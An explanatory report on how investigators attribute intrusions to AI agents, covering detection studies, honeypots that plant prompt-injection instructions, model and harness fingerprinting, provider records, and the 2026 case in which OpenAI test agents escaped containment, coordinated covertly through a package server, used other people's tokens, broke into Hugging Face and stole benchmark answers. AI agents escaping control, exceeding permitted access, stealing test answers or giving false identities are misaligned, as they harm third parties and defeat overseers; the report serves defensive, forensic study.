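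The commands are more ambiguous. The article describes them as "mechanically scripted, not typed", which is evidence against a human at a keyboard but fits a script just as well as an agent. Before sending the attack code, the intruder tested its delivery method by sending "hello" in encoded form, then "hello" and "world" in separate pieces to check that they joined correctly. To Clark this looks like an autonomous harness, but a careful programmer would run the same test. The choice of attack is more informative, because the intruder checked several possible ways out of the container in one sweep, found that one was open, and based its next steps on what each attempt returned.

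### Signs from the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left signs of another kind, many of which were mistakes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), compiled by a group of corporate security chiefs, lists parallel actions, invented log entries, repeated actions and routes that a human would not take. Elastic attributes a similar list to Hugging Face's own responders and adds malformed commands and traces of the agent's task. Each sign has at least one other possible cause:

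| Sign | Why an agent might leave it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Many actions in parallel | An operator can run many copies of an agent at once | A script, or several people working together |
| Repeating something that already worked | The copies don't share results, or one loses track of what it has done | A script that retries automatically |
| Invented log entries or incoherent input | Models sometimes make up plausible text | A deliberate attempt to confuse investigators |
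| An unusual or wasteful route | The agent pursues its task without weighing the cost or risk | A human with a goal the investigator hasn't understood |
| A skilled step followed by a malformed command | The model's abilities are uneven, or it has lost earlier information | A beginner using an expert's tools |
| Names from a benchmark in searches or files | The agent looks for material related to the test it is taking | A researcher studying that benchmark, or a planted clue |

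Even a simple sign can be hard to interpret. In the 10 May intrusion, the intruder requested secrets 12 times in 22 seconds, and Clark calls the requests redundant. An agent that had lost track of what it had done could have repeated them, but the article explains them as a way to avoid detection by spreading requests across many addresses, which a script could do just as easily.

The benchmark names are the most distinctive sign in the table because they point to a purpose. Hugging Face's intruder went after the answers to a test of AI models. An ordinary criminal has little reason to steal those, so the theft makes more sense if the intruder was an AI model taking the test.

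Both lists appeared after OpenAI had come forward, so the people who compiled them knew that the intruder was an agent, which made agent-like behaviour easy to find. To learn how useful a sign is, investigators also need to know how often it appears in intrusions by humans and scripts, and neither list includes that comparison. Elastic sensibly recommends using the signs as context for other alerts, not as rules that block activity on their own.

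Agents doing legitimate work can cause false alarms too. Sophos, another security company, found that coding agents were setting off a detection rule more than five years old. The rule looked for odd formatting that attackers used to disguise commands, and coding agents now format commands in a similar way. They also keep trying alternatives when a command fails, as a human intruder would. Investigators at a company whose programmers use coding agents should rule those agents out before treating agent-like traces as evidence of an intruder.

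### What detection studies have measured

Studies that classify sessions as human or agent can measure these errors. Most published figures come from web browsing, where a site can record mouse movements and typing as well as page requests.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained several detectors to label visitors as human or bot, then tested them on sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three detectors labelled 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agents as human. A fourth caught every agent, but it relied on features the researchers considered coincidental, such as missing scroll events. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label and trained the detectors on examples, the detectors identified the agents without error. Investigators who consider only humans and scripts as suspects could similarly mistake an agent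 for a human.

The perfect score depended on Playwright, the software through which the model controlled the browser, which doesn't produce the stream of small pointer movements that a real mouse does. The detectors still caught the agent when it replayed recordings of real human mouse movements, because Playwright delivered them in the same artificial way. They had learned to recognise remote control of a browser, and an ordinary script that used Playwright would probably look much the same. The humans and the agent also did different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between them. The humans were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, while the agent was filling in forms, reading pages and logging in.

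*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found a similar result in a fairer comparison, in which humans and seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and used a forum on the same website. Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour distinguished the agents from the humans and from one another. The paper's detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a detector that labels every visitor an agent will never miss one. Choudhary and colleagues found that their detector did this when it used a single measurement, the straightness of the pointer's path. It caught all the agents, but two out of three visitors it labelled as agents were something else. People who browse efficiently are most at risk of a false alarm. In Akamai's tests, most of the humans mistaken for agents had opened a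 page, clicked one link and left.

These error rates don't apply to an intrusion like the one on 10 May. An intruder at a command line leaves no mouse movements, and the humans in browsing studies are ordinary visitors, not skilled hackers with prepared tools. The studies show that agents can behave in measurably different ways, but an investigator can't use them to estimate how often a row of dashes or a repeated command comes from an agent.

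### How much several signs prove together

Security companies agree that investigators should look for several signs at once. ReliaQuest, for example, writes in *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks* that one indicator rarely proves the use of AI and that the evidence usually comes from several clues together. As with Lin's three radars, how much the clues prove together depends on whether they are independent. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be.

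Suppose agents carried out 50 of 1,000 intrusions. Three signs each appear in 80% of the intrusions by agents and 20% of the others, so each sign is four times as likely when the intruder is an agent. Suppose also that an investigator finds all three signs in one of these intrusions.

If the signs are independent, all three appear together in about 26 of the agent intrusions (50 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 8 of the remaining 950 (950 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so an intruder who leaves all three is an agent about 77% of the time. If a single habit produces all three signs, they always appear together, in 40 of the agent intrusions and 190 of the others. The probability of an agent is then 40 in 230, or about 17%.

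The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before seeing any signs, the odds of an agent are 1 to 19. Each independent sign multiplies them by four, so three signs give 64 to 19. One sign counted three times gives only 4 to 19. The share of intrusions that agents carry out in the first place, known as the prior, also makes a large difference:

| Prior: share of intrusions by agents | Probability with three independent signs | Probability if the three are really one sign |
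|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 4% |
| 5% | 77% | 17% |
| 30% | 96% | 63% |

Real evidence usually falls between the two extremes. In the 10 May case, the dashes, the shortened output and the disabled pause all help a program read the results, so an investigator should count them as little more than one sign. The reuse of a password within seconds has a different cause, so it adds more evidence.

How much a sign reveals depends on which explanations the investigator is comparing. Rows of dashes may be far more likely to come from an agent than from a human typing by hand, but a script that a language model wrote in advance might contain them too. The dashes are therefore almost no help in telling an agent from such a script, and the investigator needs evidence that the commands changed in response to results. The investigator also needs to count it as evidence against an agent when signs that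 an agent would probably have left are missing from the logs. Otherwise, an investigator can search a long list of possible signs, report the few that match, and make almost any intrusion look like the work of an agent.

The prior probability that an agent carried out an intrusion is hard to choose because nobody has a complete count of intrusions, and the share carried out by agents is probably changing. Two investigators could agree on every sign and still reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. They can at least state their priors, so readers can see how much of each conclusion comes from the evidence.

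### Imitation in both directions

An intruder may also plant misleading traces. A person who wants to pass for an agent can add dashes and planning comments, repeat a few commands, or mention a well-known AI benchmark. The disclosures of 2026 created a motive for this, because an investigator who concludes that the intrusion was a laboratory's test gone wrong may stop looking for a criminal. Someone planted false clues in a similar way to make the Olympic Destroyer malware look North Korean.

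Some signs are much harder to fake than others. Anyone can paste in a comment, but reacting to thousands of results within seconds, for days, requires automation that can interpret what it reads. In practice, a person would have to run an agent to fake this. An investigator would then be right that an agent carried out the attack, but could still be wrong to conclude that nobody intended it.

Agents can imitate people as well, as AISI's agent did when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which agents copied particular hacking groups, including APT28 and APT41. The researchers compared the agents' techniques with the groups' profiles in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. When the agents got far into a network, 55 to 80% of their techniques matched the profile of the group they were copying. Many groups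 share techniques, so some would have matched without imitation. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute an intrusion to a human group based on methods alone. The agents were less good at staying hidden, and their network scans and password guessing regularly set off alarms.

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, built a web agent that produced human-like mouse and keyboard input, which some existing detectors accepted as human. They also found that the timing between actions could still help defenders.

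Fast adaptation is strong evidence against a human working alone, because a human can't easily respond sensibly to every result at an agent's pace. But an agent can easily wait a minute before each command, so slow adaptation is only weak evidence for a human working alone.

### Why the signs may fade

Even intruders who aren't trying to hide may leave fewer signs as the technology improves. Several items on the Hugging Face list are failures, such as malformed commands and pointless repetition. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent running on a small language model left dead ends, blocked attempts and repeated commands that were easy to spot in the records of what it ran. A more capable model should get stuck less often, so an investigator who looks mainly for blunders will tend to miss the stronger agents.

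Other signs depend on the harness and can disappear with a software update. For example, if a harness returned each command's result separately, the model would not need to print dashes between the results. Operators can also remove obvious traces once they know about them, and ReliaQuest expects attackers to clean up easy ones such as leftover formatting and overexplained comments.

Agents are also getting better at recognising planted instructions like the one in Sysdig's second case, but for now they may respond even to those they recognise. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested five models, and all of them identified the instructions as a trick. The models still sent 27 messages to the address in the instructions over 30 runs, though no message revealed which model was running.

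Writing style may be a more durable trace. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to hide their identity and give a false name, a classifier could still identify the model from its writing 77% of the time, compared with 81% without that instruction. But they did not tell the agents to change their style, and an operator who did might make the model harder to identify.

Comparing several victims of the same intruder depends less on any one model or harness. As Clark points out, a script tends to run the same commands in the same order everywhere, including the same typing mistakes. The agent in *Tiny Enough to Break In* produced different command sequences from run to run. If two organisations find the same intruder's address in their logs but quite different commands, a fixed script is an unlikely explanation. They can make this comparison only if both have kept the full text of the commands,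 the results and the exact times, and many organisations delete such records within weeks.

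## Identifying the model and the company behind the traffic

An investigator who concludes that an AI agent carried out an intrusion must still find out which model it ran on and who was running it. The model's developer may have had no part in the attack, since a criminal can rent a commercial model or download an open-weight one. Knowing the model still helps, because the developer of a commercial model may hold records that identify the operator.

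### Decoys with instructions for a language model

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted honeypots, or decoy computers, to catch AI agents. Their organisation, Palisade Research, put decoys at ten internet addresses in several countries. The decoys showed intruders a message addressed to "you, LLM", with a request to run a command called cat8193 before continuing their task. Hiding instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection.

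An ordinary bot can't understand the message, and a human needs several seconds to read it and type the command. In Reworr and Volkov's tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore counted an intruder that obeyed the message as a potential agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

In about three months, the decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts, 8 of which looked like the work of agents. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 potential agents came from seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of the agents, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate intruders.

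These counts cover only agents that obeyed the message, and one that ignored it would have passed for an ordinary bot. The timing test can also miss slow agents. In one session the intruder obeyed the message but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. The intruder of 10 May 2026, probably an agent, would also have been too slow to pass the timing test.

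Newer models recognise planted instructions to name themselves and don't comply, so the instructions now warn the intruder more than they identify it. In 12 of the 21 runs that Pasquini and colleagues examined for suspicion in *Say Shibboleth*, the agent called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the instruction. One agent told its operator that the decoy was meant to collect agents' fingerprints.

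Direct questions did no better in *Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and de Carvalho Voltani, 2026), a study of agents attacking simulated industrial equipment. In a preliminary test with 360 captured agents, three of the four groups gave no genuine answer when asked about their identity and orders. The fourth group recited a cover story, as its instructions required. Agents were much more likely to fill in what looked like a routine diagnostic form, but they invented the organisations they named, such as "ABC Corporation".

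The researchers consider the software details on the forms genuine, but the agents described that software in nine different ways, and some of these descriptions may have been guesses too. Every agent ran on the same model, so the study can't show whether a form could be used to tell one model from another.

### Making the agent give a name

Pasquini and colleagues got better results by requiring agents to name their model before opening a session. One of their decoys offered passwords and keys through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to software tools, and rejected obvious placeholders for the model's name. Agents named their model correctly in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the question as hostile during the attack.

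In a larger test with 15 models and three decoys, agents gave their true name at some point in 89% of runs, but they gave a false one in 32%. In one run, Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 different names. The most common false names belonged to retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 used GPT-4o. A victim who trusted such a name in its logs would blame Anthropic or OpenAI for another company's model. The researchers avoided most of these errors by listing common false names and accepting the first valid name that wasn't on the list, which was right in 89% of runs.

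An operator can make the name an agent declares unreliable with one instruction. In tests, agents told to give a particular false name did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The investigator then has to identify the model from its behavior.

### Fingerprinting a model from its answers

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) showed that a model can be identified from its answers to up to eight fixed questions, even when asking for its name doesn't work. A classifier trained on known models analyzes the answers. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different settings. For example, a model asked about the size of its training set will often give a false figure, but that figure tends to be characteristic of the model. LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with more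 than 95% accuracy.

Modified models are harder to identify, and an attacker may well use one, such as an open-weight model with its refusals removed. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parent models of 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11, though the paper proposes a competing method.

The larger obstacle is that LLMmap has to put questions to the model and read its replies, while a victim sees only what the intruder does to the victim's systems. Some later tools identify agents by their actions, but the investigator still has to set the agent's task, and an intruder already has a task from someone else. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) gives a coding agent exercises that reveal how it checks its work, recovers from failures and handles a conflict between a specification and its tests. *AgentTrace* (2026)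 has agents use tools that accept only strictly formatted input, and identifies the model from the resulting records.

An intruder's commands also contain less information than a written answer. Most models would use nearly the same short command to list the files in a folder. The harness and the task affect the commands too, and the victim never sees the model's reasoning or the commands it runs on its operator's own machine. According to Pasquini and colleagues, an earlier tool called Trace identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent ran on a decoy. But it had only seven models to choose from, each from a different family, and was tested in a single scenario.

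This kind of accuracy can disappear when the harness changes. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of agents running on 14 models as they searched for information and shopped online. With one harness, the highest F1 score for any model was 96%. (F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right.) A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another did little better than chance. Training on both harnesses raised the average F1 score to between 74% and 81%.

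The classifier was also poor at detecting sessions from models that were not in its training data. This is a serious weakness in cases like those of 2026, because a laboratory may be testing an unreleased model for which no outsider has a fingerprint. A classifier that can only choose from a list of known models will attribute such a session to another company's model.

A decoy can gather more evidence by making the intruder write. Before releasing its credentials, the MCP decoy in *Say Shibboleth* asked for short documents such as a risk assessment and a log entry, as a real company's system might. A classifier then compared the agent's wording with samples from known models. Choosing among 15 candidates, it named the right model in 45% of runs on that decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Using the declared name when there was a valid one, and writing style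 otherwise, raised accuracy to 90–92%.

Pasquini and colleagues reported 77% accuracy for agents told to hide their identity, but this came from an easier test with six models and one task, all of which the classifier had already seen. The experiments also excluded many of the most capable commercial models because they refused to carry out the attacks. A laboratory's agent with reduced refusals is therefore one of the harder cases to judge from these results.

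### Identifying the harness

Harnesses differ in how they process each result before the model sees it. Some hide anything that looks like a password or key. Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that leaks three credentials, any of which lets the agent continue, and checked which one the agent sent back. Two of the credentials are tokens, which are strings of two or three parts that a server accepts as proof of identity.

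| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shows it | Hides it | Shows it | Shows it |
| Two-part token | Hides it | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
| Three-part token | Hides it | Hides it | Shows it | Shows it |

An agent that logs in with the complete three-part token can't be using Hermes Agent or OpenClaw with their normal settings. To separate the other two harnesses, the decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the harness gives up or moves on. It also checks whether the harness sends several requests at once or waits for each answer. These tests identified the right harness in 92% of runs. They need little data from the model, but a software update could change any of the behaviours they rely on. Knowing the harness may not narrow the search much, since anyone can download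 Hermes Agent or OpenCode.

### Addresses, signatures and agent identifiers

The source IP address of some traffic identifies the company behind it. Laboratories publish the addresses from which certain products connect to other organisations, mainly so that customers can allow them through their firewalls. An address listed in OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* identifies a network that OpenAI operates, but not the user or workspace. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists similar ranges, which Anthropic uses across its services without offering separate addresses to each customer.

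These lists help only when the laboratory's own computers contact the victim. If a customer runs an agent on a rented server, the harness connects to the laboratory to get the model's output and connects separately to the victim. The victim sees the rented server's address and may find no evidence in its network logs that a laboratory was involved.

Other technical details identify the software making a connection. A program opening an encrypted connection first lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) combined such details with browser information and could distinguish six web agents from humans and from one another. Features meant to hide the agents often made them easier to detect.

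*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) likewise set out to distinguish agent products, and ran three of them on the same model so that differences between models wouldn't affect the comparison. Such methods may recognise a company's browsing product, but an intruder at a command line often uses ordinary tools. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues published in detail, every request came from curl, a common data-transfer program whose use doesn't help identify the model.

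The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing a more reliable way to identify automated traffic, called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the draft standard. A company creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. Its software signs each request with the secret key and includes the address of the published key. The receiving site fetches the published key and checks the signature.

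Making a valid signature requires the laboratory's secret key, whereas anyone can put the laboratory's name in a request. The signature doesn't show who was operating the agent, whether the agent was harmless or whether it had permission. If the signature covers only the name of the receiving site, someone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

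OpenAI already uses the system for one product, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. The browser signs its requests and gives chatgpt.com as the address for checking them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The standard is late, since specifications were due by the end of April 2026 under the milestones in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* history, but the working group's first version of this draft dates from September.

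Researchers have also proposed identifiers for individual agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to those who deal with it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a scheme in which the company deploying an agent would attach an identifier to some of the agent's outputs, which could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists incident response among the uses of such IDs, but warns that someone could steal one. An investigator would therefore have to establish whether the named agent had really acted.

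Signatures and identifiers both depend on cooperation. Meunier and Major write that their protocol "targets honest clients", and a criminal can leave requests unsigned. An agent acting outside containment may also send unsigned requests without trying to hide, because software around the model adds the signature. If the agent takes over another company's server and sends commands from there, it bypasses that software. Web Bot Auth also covers only web requests, so it wouldn't mark a remote login or a direct connection to a database. A missing signature is therefore no evidence that a laboratory wasn't involved.

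### Records held by the model's provider

The strongest link is often in the records of the provider, the company that runs the model and sends its output to the operator's harness. The model's commands pass through the provider's computers before they reach the victim, and the harness usually sends the results back to the model. The provider may therefore have a copy of the commands and results that appear in the victim's logs, and a record of which account paid for them.

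Only the provider can search these records, and outsiders depend on it even when it cooperates. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying the July intrusion for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI had made no redactions important to METR's conclusions apart from those noted in the report.

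A victim can help a provider's security team search by giving it the exact commands, their times and time zone, and the names of any files or accounts the intruder created. Unusual text that the victim's systems returned is especially valuable, because an obscure error message from the victim's database is unlikely to appear in a customer's transcript at the right moment by coincidence. The victim should change any exposed passwords before sending these details, and should ask the provider to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

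A defender could prepare for this search by setting up a decoy that gives each visitor a different harmless phrase. The phrase would reach the provider when the harness passed the text to the model, so the victim wouldn't need to access the intruder's computer. Ordinary words would work better than a fake key because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw would hide some keys before they reached the model.

A provider can check its own records and confirm a match without handing anything over, but the law may restrict it from disclosing a customer's identity or transcripts. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what communications providers may disclose. Where it applies, police generally need a warrant for message contents. A victim can sue an unnamed intruder and ask the court for a subpoena, which may produce account details but not message contents. In England, a victim can seek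 a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to help identify the wrongdoer.

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 with email and data storage in mind, so lawyers can argue about how it applies to an agent's transcripts. Customer privacy is less of an obstacle to disclosure when a laboratory ran the agent for its own test, because the laboratory can choose to share its own records.

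Even full access may not identify the operator. The account could belong to a reseller that passes on requests from many customers, in which case the investigator has to ask the reseller too. The intruder may also have used a stolen access key, so the name on the bill could be another victim's. Some records may not exist, because providers delete old transcripts and agree with some business customers not to keep any.

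An open-weight model running on the operator's own machine sends nothing to its developer, so the developer has no records to search. If the operator rented the machine, the hosting company may have payment and connection records, but it wouldn't normally have the model's transcripts. Investigators then have to seize the machine or rely on the attacker's mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues cite a case in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model running in Hermes Agent because the attacker had accidentally exposed its session logs and configuration files.

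### Limits on probing an intruder

A victim might try to get those files by breaking into the intruder's machine. Pasquini and colleagues describe one experimental defence that tricks an agent into compromising its operator's computer, and another that plants files which run the defender's code when the attacker opens them. They regard such methods as a form of hacking back and don't consider them generally applicable.

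The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law under which Morris was convicted, has no exception for victims who break into an attacker's computer. The computer used in an attack may also belong to someone else. Someone who struck back at the container used against Hugging Face would have hit another victim, a customer of Modal.

Recording an intruder's actions on one's own systems, including a decoy, carries much less legal risk. Sending further questions to the intruder's model is legally less clear. Pasquini and colleagues ran LLMmap only on applications they controlled, and say others should get the owner's permission before using it, which a victim can't easily do with an unknown intruder. A planted instruction can also have unintended effects, because an agent that follows it may hold credentials to someone else's systems. If the instruction is on a working server, the victim's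 own coding agents may read it too.

Decoys must also be in place before the intruder arrives, and they must look real. In one experiment that Pasquini and colleagues cite, a hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when it had a list of clues to look for, compared with 19% without the list. Most victims will have no decoy, only their ordinary logs and whatever a provider is willing to look up.

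## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026 Hugging Face had its own logs but didn't know whose model had broken in, so it had no provider to ask. OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, didn't know that the agents had reached Hugging Face. The two companies connected their evidence on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, largely because of an alert about something else.

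OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, took over a Modal customer's sandbox, and used it as a base. On 11 July they uploaded specially prepared datasets to Hugging Face. The machines that processed these datasets first leaked credentials and later ran the agents' commands. The agents then moved into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

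### Late alerts and two sets of logs

Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to pick out real threats from its many daily security alerts. Hugging Face credits the system with finding the intrusion by connecting several alerts, but it connected them late. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, several security tools reacted during the attack but rated their alerts too low, so nobody understood the full attack in time. The attack was also busiest on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

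Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline at length. The timeline groups the roughly 17,600 recorded actions into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to noze's breakdown, 7,677 of the actions (44%) took place on Saturday 11 July.

These actions include 3,779 on 9 July, a day the agents spent escaping from OpenAI's environment and setting up their base before they reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, in a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Accounts that give four days or more include the preparation.

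Hugging Face could reconstruct the preparation because, while stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's sandbox and matched them with its own. Investigators can check one set against the other, since a command recorded in the sandbox should have a visible effect on the victim's machines at about the same time. Few victims get to see logs from the machine an attacker is working from. Investigators who want to copy logs from such a machine should get its owner's permission or go through the police, because the owner is usually another victim.

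### Why Hugging Face changed models

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face gave the logs to its own analysis agents. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending their providers large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze, and their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

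Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and reported that the work took hours instead of days. Evron, who hosted a briefing by the team, wrote in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Both figures are estimates, since nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

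Providers can't easily fix this problem because a responder and an attacker may submit exactly the same code, and an attacker can claim to be a responder. Hugging Face did not argue for removing the safeguards. Providers could instead vet security teams in advance, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. But vetting comes too late for a company that applies in the middle of an attack, and a vetted company would still be sending stolen passwords to an outsider. Until investigators know whose model attacked them, they may even be sending the evidence to the company responsible. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends testing a capable open-weight model before it is needed.

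The local model also helped to decode the agents' traffic, which they had compressed, scrambled with a key and split into pieces. A plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Its team could read the rest once it had reproduced the key. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents had carelessly left encryption keys behind. A victim that relied on a plain search would have missed the other 75% and might have left those credentials working.

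### Preserving evidence and checking a model's analysis

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, explains that the agents had scattered benchmark code that responders couldn't distinguish from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Rebuilding was the safe choice, but it erases evidence, so investigators need to copy the evidence first.

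Investigators should start with whatever disappears soonest. A computer's memory, running programs and open connections are lost when it shuts down, and a short-lived container may delete itself within minutes. Disks come next, along with logs from cloud services, code repositories and remote-access systems, which may be deleted automatically unless someone suspends the deletion. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Losey also counts the agents' messages and the trail of human decisions as evidence. For each copy, investigators should record who made it, when, and the time zone of the machine's clock. They should also store its cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

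A laboratory also has to protect the transcripts and its records of each agent's instructions, the model it ran on and the safeguards in force. OpenAI's investigation depended on this kind of care. Its staff saved the files in an outside account before removing them from public view, and those files led the investigation to Hugging Face.

An analysis by a model needs checking even when it looks complete. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had around 1,300 very long transcripts to study. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable", and found that their classifiers had missed several relevant cases. The investigators also misread the name "PHASEONE" themselves. They first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of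 an agent's name.

The simplest check is to have the model cite the exact log lines behind every claim and have a person read them. A SANS research project on AI-assisted forensics likewise requires a trained responder to validate the findings. Tasks that ordinary software can do, such as counting events or putting them in order, are better left to it. Decoding is also easy to verify. The agents used a compression format with a built-in checksum, so data unscrambled with the wrong key will normally fail to open. Their messages also carried sequence numbers, and a gap suggests a missing message.

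It is harder to check what the model left out. A person can read a random sample of the events it dismissed. If a sample of 300 contains nothing important, there is 95% confidence that less than 1% of all the dismissed events are important. Among 10,000 dismissed events, that could still mean as many as 100 important ones. An attacker's logs can also mislead the analysing model, because they can contain invented entries or text that reads like an instruction. The model should have no internet access and no working credentials.

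### The missing explanation on 16 July

The intrusion involved two OpenAI models. The main one was a research prototype that nobody outside the company could use. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was sold to the public, but its safeguards were weaker because OpenAI had reduced them for a test, not because someone had jailbroken it. Hugging Face was therefore wrong when it first guessed that the model was either a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one.

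Neither guess included a laboratory's own test, although some of the evidence pointed to one. That evidence included the security-research harness and, according to Evron's notes from the briefing, benchmark names "throughout the traces". The stolen datasets also appeared to contain material from ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym.

Hugging Face may not have recognised all of this by 16 July, three days after the attack ended. But it could have tested the idea with little effort, because only a few companies run such evaluations on their most capable models, and a victim can ask each of them to search its records without accusing anyone. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer.

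### What OpenAI had missed

Signs of trouble at OpenAI went back at least two months and centred on its internal package server, which ran software called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

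By 26 May, OpenAI agents in training had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, others went through a separate web-access service and found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. Without the users' permission, they used tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed web traffic. This happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

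An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was systematically checking which machines on the research network would answer. The responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

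The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained full administrative control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and set up a replacement. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the vendor, on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

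OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June, but this information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests. Some of the May signs could have passed for ordinary training glitches. But any security team would consider an intruder with administrative control of a shared server a serious incident, and responders had reason to suspect the agents.

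OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own review, by people who already knew what to look for.

### From an internal alert to the match

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory, which occurred because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI, this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

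By 17:37 UTC the responders had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs. They also found that an earlier run had stored a file on the platform of the unnamed Organization 1. They followed that file to a single account where the agents had been keeping data and attack tools. The preserved files included credentials for Hugging Face.

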